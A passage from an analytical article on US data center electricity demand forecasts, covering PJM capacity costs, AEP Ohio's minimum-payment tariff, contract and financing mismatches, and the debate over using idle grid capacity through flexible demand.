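In spring 2026, Lacey opened a Latitude Media episode by saying, "We are entering an electricity supercycle." He was now stating as fact what the December article had described as a belief that grew out of the scaling argument. His doubts in the episode were about supply, as he questioned whether the country was as short of power as people claimed.

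Some forecasters had become more cautious by then. PJM issued a lower outlook on January 14, 2026, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy. Two months earlier, Wilson and colleagues had expected PJM to raise its forecast, because it was considering adjustments that could add as much as 27 gigawatts for 2030. In August, the Berkeley economist Severin Borenstein told a conference that "everyone understands that's not a real number," referring to projected data center demand (Daneman, 2026, *Data Center Demand Booming, but Supply Is Facing Constraints*). He also thought there was too little capacity for what would come online within three years.

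Wilson had told Utility Dive that 2026 would probably show whether the growth was arriving. National consumption is rising, but much more slowly than the average of 5.7 percent a year through 2030 that utilities' forecasts imply. The U.S. Energy Information Administration expects an increase of 2.2 percent in 2026 and 1.6 percent in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027* (Walton, 2026) reports that the agency attributes the growth to data centers and manufacturing. To reach the utilities' 2030 total after two years at those rates, consumption would have to grow by about 8.3 percent a year from 2028 to 2030, a pace the country last saw in the 1950s. That would be an extreme acceleration, though some acceleration is likely because Freed expected much of the new load only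 from 2027 on.

Data centers can grow quickly while national demand grows slowly. The insurance broker Howden put their growth at 19 percent a year, according to *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026). If they use 5 percent of the country's electricity, that growth would add about 1 percent a year to national demand. Development Docket (2026), a site that covers local energy projects, reports that the International Energy Agency has found data centers are already the largest single driver of U.S. demand growth.

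Most newer forecasts are higher. In *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) projects that data centers will use 9 to 17 percent of U.S. electricity by 2030, a range 60 percent higher than in its earlier scenarios. Walton (2026) reported in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* that the research firm BloombergNEF used a chip-based model to project about 118 gigawatts of data center demand in 2030. Because this is total demand, comparing it with the utilities' 90 gigawatts of growth requires knowing how much data centers use now.

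Analysts also disagree about how much electricity data centers use now. The Electric Power Research Institute puts their share of US electricity at 4 to 5 percent, or around 195 terawatt-hours a year. S&P Global Energy's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* puts their use at 366 terawatt-hours in 2025, more than Shah expected in 2030, and forecasts 728 by the end of the decade. At a load factor of 80 percent, the lower estimate of current use is about 28 gigawatts and the higher one about 52. BloombergNEF's total would then mean growth of 90 gigawatts from the lower estimate, which matches the utilities' forecast, or 66 from the higher one, which matches the market analysts' forecast that Wilson used to correct the utilities' figure.

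## What the coverage says happens if the forecasts are wrong

In the February 2025 episode about DeepSeek, Lacey asked what would happen to the energy contracts companies were signing if the data centers ended up underused. Jigar Shah answered that the customer should pay either way. Much of the later coverage is about how to ensure that customers do, and whether utilities could build less.

### Overbuilding and underbuilding

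A utility still has to pay for the plant and lines it builds if the expected demand never arrives. Shah told Lacey, according to Latitude Media's transcript, that the cost of an upgrade normally "gets peanut buttered" across every customer in the territory. If the data center uses less power than planned, part of its share of that cost shifts to the other customers.

Katherine Hamilton warned against overbuilding "like Calpine did in 2017." The comparison is useful, but the date is wrong. Calpine, a power producer, built gas plants rapidly around 2000 and filed for bankruptcy in December 2005. In 2017 it agreed to be sold to private investors. Calpine sold its power on the open market, so its shareholders and lenders took much of the loss, whereas a regulated utility can often pass the cost to its customers. Shah said that at $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt, independent producers would be too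 afraid of getting stuck with new gas plants to build them, and only companies that could charge ratepayers would go ahead.

In PJM, customers start paying before the data centers exist, because the grid operator buys capacity in advance. Its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, linked about $6.2 billion of the December 2025 auction's cost to unbuilt data centers, according to Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction*. Joseph Bowring, who runs the firm, told the Associated Press that "nobody really knows" how much of the forecast is speculative. *The AI bubble may be showing up in an unexpected place* (Levy, 2025) also quoted Vincent Sorgi, chief executive of the utility owner PPL, who said the near-term risk of overbuilding generation "simply does not exist." PPL expects data centers to more than triple its Pennsylvania utility's peak demand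 by 2030, and it said developers had backed the projects in its forecast with financial commitments.

If planners build too little, new customers wait years for a connection, or the grid operator connects them and runs short of power. In November 2025, the monitor complained to federal regulators that PJM was proposing to connect large data centers on terms that would sometimes require blackouts, according to Bloomberg's *Grid Watchdog Wants PJM to Have Authority to Reject Data Centers* (2025). This complaint is compatible with Bowring's doubts about the forecast, because PJM's customers could pay to serve some data centers that never open and still face shortages if most of the others open.

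### Minimum payments in Ohio and Louisiana

In the same conversation, Lacey raised a possible remedy: American Electric Power (AEP) had proposed that data centers in Ohio pay for at least 85 percent of their predicted demand. More exactly, according to Power Magazine, the minimum is 85 percent of the capacity in the customer's contract. A customer that reserves 500 megawatts and uses 200 still pays for 425. Under AEP's earlier minimum of 65 percent, reported by the law firm Vorys, it would have paid for 325.

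AEP says the charge covers the infrastructure that brings electricity to the data center. It therefore protects other customers if a new transmission line sits idle, but protects them much less from the cost of an idle power plant or from PJM's capacity costs.

Ohio's utility commission ordered the tariff on July 9, 2025, choosing a settlement backed by its own staff and the state's consumer advocate over one backed by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and a manufacturers' group, according to PUCO (2025). The tariff covers new data centers above 25 megawatts. Contracts run for 12 years, including up to four in which the customer's demand and minimum charges rise. The customer in the example would owe minimum charges on the full 425 megawatts only after those years. Five years later, it could leave by paying another 36 months of minimum charges, but this would save it nothing on those charges because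 only three years of the contract would remain.

AEP Ohio told regulators in February 2026 that the tariff had "right-sized" its pipeline. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks* reports that developers had expressed interest in more than 30 gigawatts. They applied for about 13 when the utility asked for formal study requests and a fee, and eventually signed contracts for 5.6.

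The drop doesn't show that the other 24 gigawatts were phantom requests. AEP Ohio had refused new data center connections since March 2023, so some serious developers may have gone elsewhere rather than wait, and others may have disliked the tariff's terms. Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that such terms could drive data centers to other states, and urges the Ohio Supreme Court to reverse the tariff.

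Ryan Ausberger, president of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, objected that the 30 gigawatts had never been a planning forecast and that AEP Ohio had not changed what it told PJM about future demand (Evans, 2026, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*). AEP Ohio had said it would now use the smaller figure in PJM's transmission planning. If it does, the tariff will have improved the demand forecast, in addition to dividing up the cost of a wrong one.

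AEP Ohio signed about 68 percent of its contracted data center load, 12.2 of 17.9 gigawatts, before the new tariff terms took effect. Those customers are exempt from the tariff for now, according to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, although a pending rate case could change that.

Lacey also cited Entergy's agreement with Meta in Louisiana. He said that, unlike the Ohio charge, it includes minimum payments to cover the cost of new generation, and that Meta will also share the costs of the existing system. Shah still thought other people would subsidize the project. He said the new gas plants would need larger pipelines, which gas customers would pay for through their monthly bills.

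Shah recalled about 20 utilities, mostly in the Southeast, telling him they thought they had to offer every customer the same industrial rate. When he pressed them, they conceded that a data center could volunteer to pay more, as Google had already done in Nevada to buy geothermal power. Hamilton called the idea that it was illegal to treat large customers differently "patently false," because large industrial customers negotiate their own deals all the time.

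In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other technology companies signed a White House pledge to pay for their own power and grid connections. Latitude Media asked in its podcast feed notes for that week's *Open Circuit* episode whether the pledge was "just political theater."

### Five-year customers and 20-year financing

A minimum payment protects other customers only while the contract lasts and the customer can pay. Hyperscalers prefer short contracts, often of five years, while power plants need 20-year financing, according to Latitude Media's December 2025 article. A five-year customer would have to renew three times to cover a 20-year loan. Peter Nulsen, a managing director at the investment firm Generate Capital, said at the 2025 Transition-AI conference that he might be able to underwrite one renewal, but that with two or three "you have to think a lot harder." Even Ohio's 12-year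 contracts would end eight years before a 20-year loan was repaid.

Nulsen said investors now face load, contract, credit and sequencing risk at once. The demand may not appear, the contract may end too soon, the customer may run out of money, or the data center and its power supply may not be ready at the same time. Sequencing risk is harder to manage when a project includes both the data center and its power supply, because the developer, tenant, utility, builders and lenders all have to keep to one schedule, and a delay by any of them delays the rest.

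Allison Clements said at the conference that will-serve letters no longer mean anything, which adds to the sequencing risk. A developer can hold a signed connection agreement and still not get power on the promised date, because utilities are overwhelmed, equipment is scarce and local opponents can block upgrades. A finished data center without power can't earn the money to repay its lenders.

Brian Janous saw the same mismatch in the largest projects announced in early 2026. He counted 60 to 80 gigawatts of them, including a nine-gigawatt, $33 billion plan in Piketon, Ohio, and doubted that investors could finance them. He told Lacey that the projects had developers and willing lenders, but no customer had committed to buying the power for 20 years. Some of the feared overbuilding may therefore never happen, because lenders will refuse to finance it without such a customer.

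### The 100-gigawatt debate

Janous made that point in late March 2026, on an episode of *Open Circuit* about whether the country needs to build as much as forecasts imply. Lacey began with the Brattle report on how much of the grid sits idle. If utilities add customers outside peak hours, they don't have to build as much. He told his guests that Brattle's modeling showed this could free up another 100 gigawatts, according to Latitude Media's transcript.

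That figure does not appear in the report. It probably comes from a February 2025 Duke University study, which Janous mentioned as the basis for Brattle's work. According to Utility Dive, the Duke researchers found that the grid could take on 76 to 126 gigawatts of new load if the new customers cut their use by 0.25 to 1 percent of their yearly maximum, which is equivalent to switching off for 22 to 88 hours a year. The 100 gigawatts is therefore available only to customers willing to make those cuts.

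*The Untapped Grid* (Hledik, Lam and Peters, 2026) estimates how electricity rates would change. It models a utility with a peak of 3,000 megawatts that gains 1,000 megawatts of new load, half of it from large customers such as data centers. If the utility builds new plants and lines for nearly all of the new load, rates rise by 1.4 percent. Rates fall by 3.4 percent if half of the large-customer load needs no new capacity, because those customers cut their use at peak times or supply their own power, and the utility also pays for 500 megawatts of batteries, efficiency and flexible demand. Scaled up to the whole country, the second approach would save consumers $110 billion to $170 billion over ten years.

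The national figure is extrapolated from one hypothetical utility, and Hledik and colleagues call their analysis a proof of concept. The sponsors also have a stake in the result. Brattle Group's *New Brattle Report Finds Better Utilization of Existing Power Grid* lists Google, Tesla and several companies that sell energy equipment or services among the members of the coalition that helped commission the analysis.

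Janous thought 100 gigawatts was "right on." He argued that construction had become so expensive that rates would rise unless utilities got more use out of the existing grid. Caroline Golin agreed with the rough size but thought the capacity would be harder to capture than such reports imply. She said utilities often don't know where their spare capacity is, and markets don't reward people for freeing it up. She described a multi-gigawatt project at Google that the utility wouldn't connect because it was 200 megawatts short. After Google pressed the point, the utility's representative said investment in local distribution equipment could probably free up the 200 megawatts, a possibility nobody had raised before.

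The model also shows why a utility might not look for ways to improve utilization. Its earnings rise by 23 percent if it does so and by 37 percent if it builds new infrastructure. Building raises earnings more because regulators let utilities earn a return on construction spending.

Lacey then cited critics who considered the idea "small ball" when the country should be building transmission and reforming its markets. Janous replied that using the existing grid better would let utilities accept customers sooner and pay for large lines later. Lacey also raised an objection from the researcher Xiao Wang that if a one-gigawatt data center overloads the grid in one place, cutting a gigawatt of demand elsewhere may not help. Janous accepted this and said developers should choose their sites more carefully. Golin thought it might take two megawatts of cuts elsewhere to make room for one, but that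 this was no reason to give up. Wang's objection matters because a national total doesn't show whether the spare capacity is where developers want to build.

### Flexibility as a "regulatory fiction"

In November 2025, PJM's market monitor had already called the idea that data centers would cut their use when asked a "regulatory fiction." The monitor modeled adding 20 gigawatts of data centers, according to Latitude Media's *Is data center flexibility a regulatory fiction*. If all of them agreed to cut their use in emergencies, other customers would pay an extra $396 million a year. If a tenth refused, the extra cost would be $5.48 billion, almost 14 times as much. Those two gigawatts make such a difference because the model assumes that the shortfall pushes the capacity market into scarcity pricing.

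PJM can ask customers to reduce demand but can't switch them off. Arushi Sharma Frank, an adviser to Emerald AI, which sells software for flexible data centers, agreed that this made the current promises hard to rely on. She said Texas was better placed because ERCOT can send enforceable instructions to a particular site and penalize customers that ignore them. The monitor's objection is therefore stronger as a criticism of PJM's rules at the time than as a claim about what data centers can physically do. PJM has since proposed that data centers without enough capacity of their own would have to cut back when supplies are tight, according to Ascend Analytics' *PJM's Big Experiment is About to Begin*.

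Flexibility makes a wrong forecast cheaper because a utility can add batteries and demand reductions in small amounts. If a utility expects 1,000 megawatts of new load and only 400 arrive, a 1,000-megawatt plant would leave 600 megawatts idle. A utility that adds resources in 100-megawatt steps as customers connect could stop at about 400. Hledik and colleagues make the same argument about the risk of overbuilding. The utility still needs a forecast to decide on anything that takes years to build. It also has to predict whether flexible customers will cut their use when asked, a prediction the monitor doesn't trust.

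Golin wanted to begin with investments that would be worth making whether AI needed 100 gigawatts, 70 or 30. She expected companies to find a use for new power plants eventually, and was "much more worried about grid capital waste."

### What developers said in April 2026

Lacey put some of these questions to two developers at the 2026 Transition-AI conference. Ian Black of Digital Realty, which runs about 300 data centers, said utilities kept showing him graphs showing that their large-load tariffs had removed 80 percent of applicants, according to Latitude Media's transcript. He was unimpressed, saying that grid operators had demanded similar deposits from wind and solar developers in 2013 and 2014, and their queues had still grown until federal regulators stepped in. Holly Adams of Beale Infrastructure was more positive, because with a tariff she at least knew what she had to do to connect.

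Both had expected tariffs to settle the argument over who pays, but state legislatures were now taking it up again. Black said officials in Virginia had told him, "Nobody votes for me if I say yes to you." A developer can be serious enough to put down a deposit and still not get a town's approval for the site. Beale had dropped a project in Oklahoma because of local opposition, even though it had already secured the power. Adams was asking the utility whether Beale could use that power elsewhere.

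Developers are also under pressure to bring their own generation. A public utility near Tulsa offered Beale its remaining spare capacity and told the company to find the rest of what it needed. Black had spent a year and a half negotiating one contract in the West, but signed another in 20 days because Digital Realty would supply its own power. When a developer supplies its own power, much of the risk of an idle plant moves from other customers to the developer and its lenders.

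Generating power on site also creates a new risk. Black put the cost of a data center at $10 to $13 per watt and a gas plant at about $2.50. At a 500-megawatt site, a $1.25 billion plant could fail and leave a data center worth at least $5 billion without power. When he raised this with a room full of utility representatives, they laughed and said that was why he would never build his own plant. Black told them that hyperscalers wouldn't wait seven years for PJM to plan new transmission. If he is right, some utilities could build for customers that have left to generate their own power.
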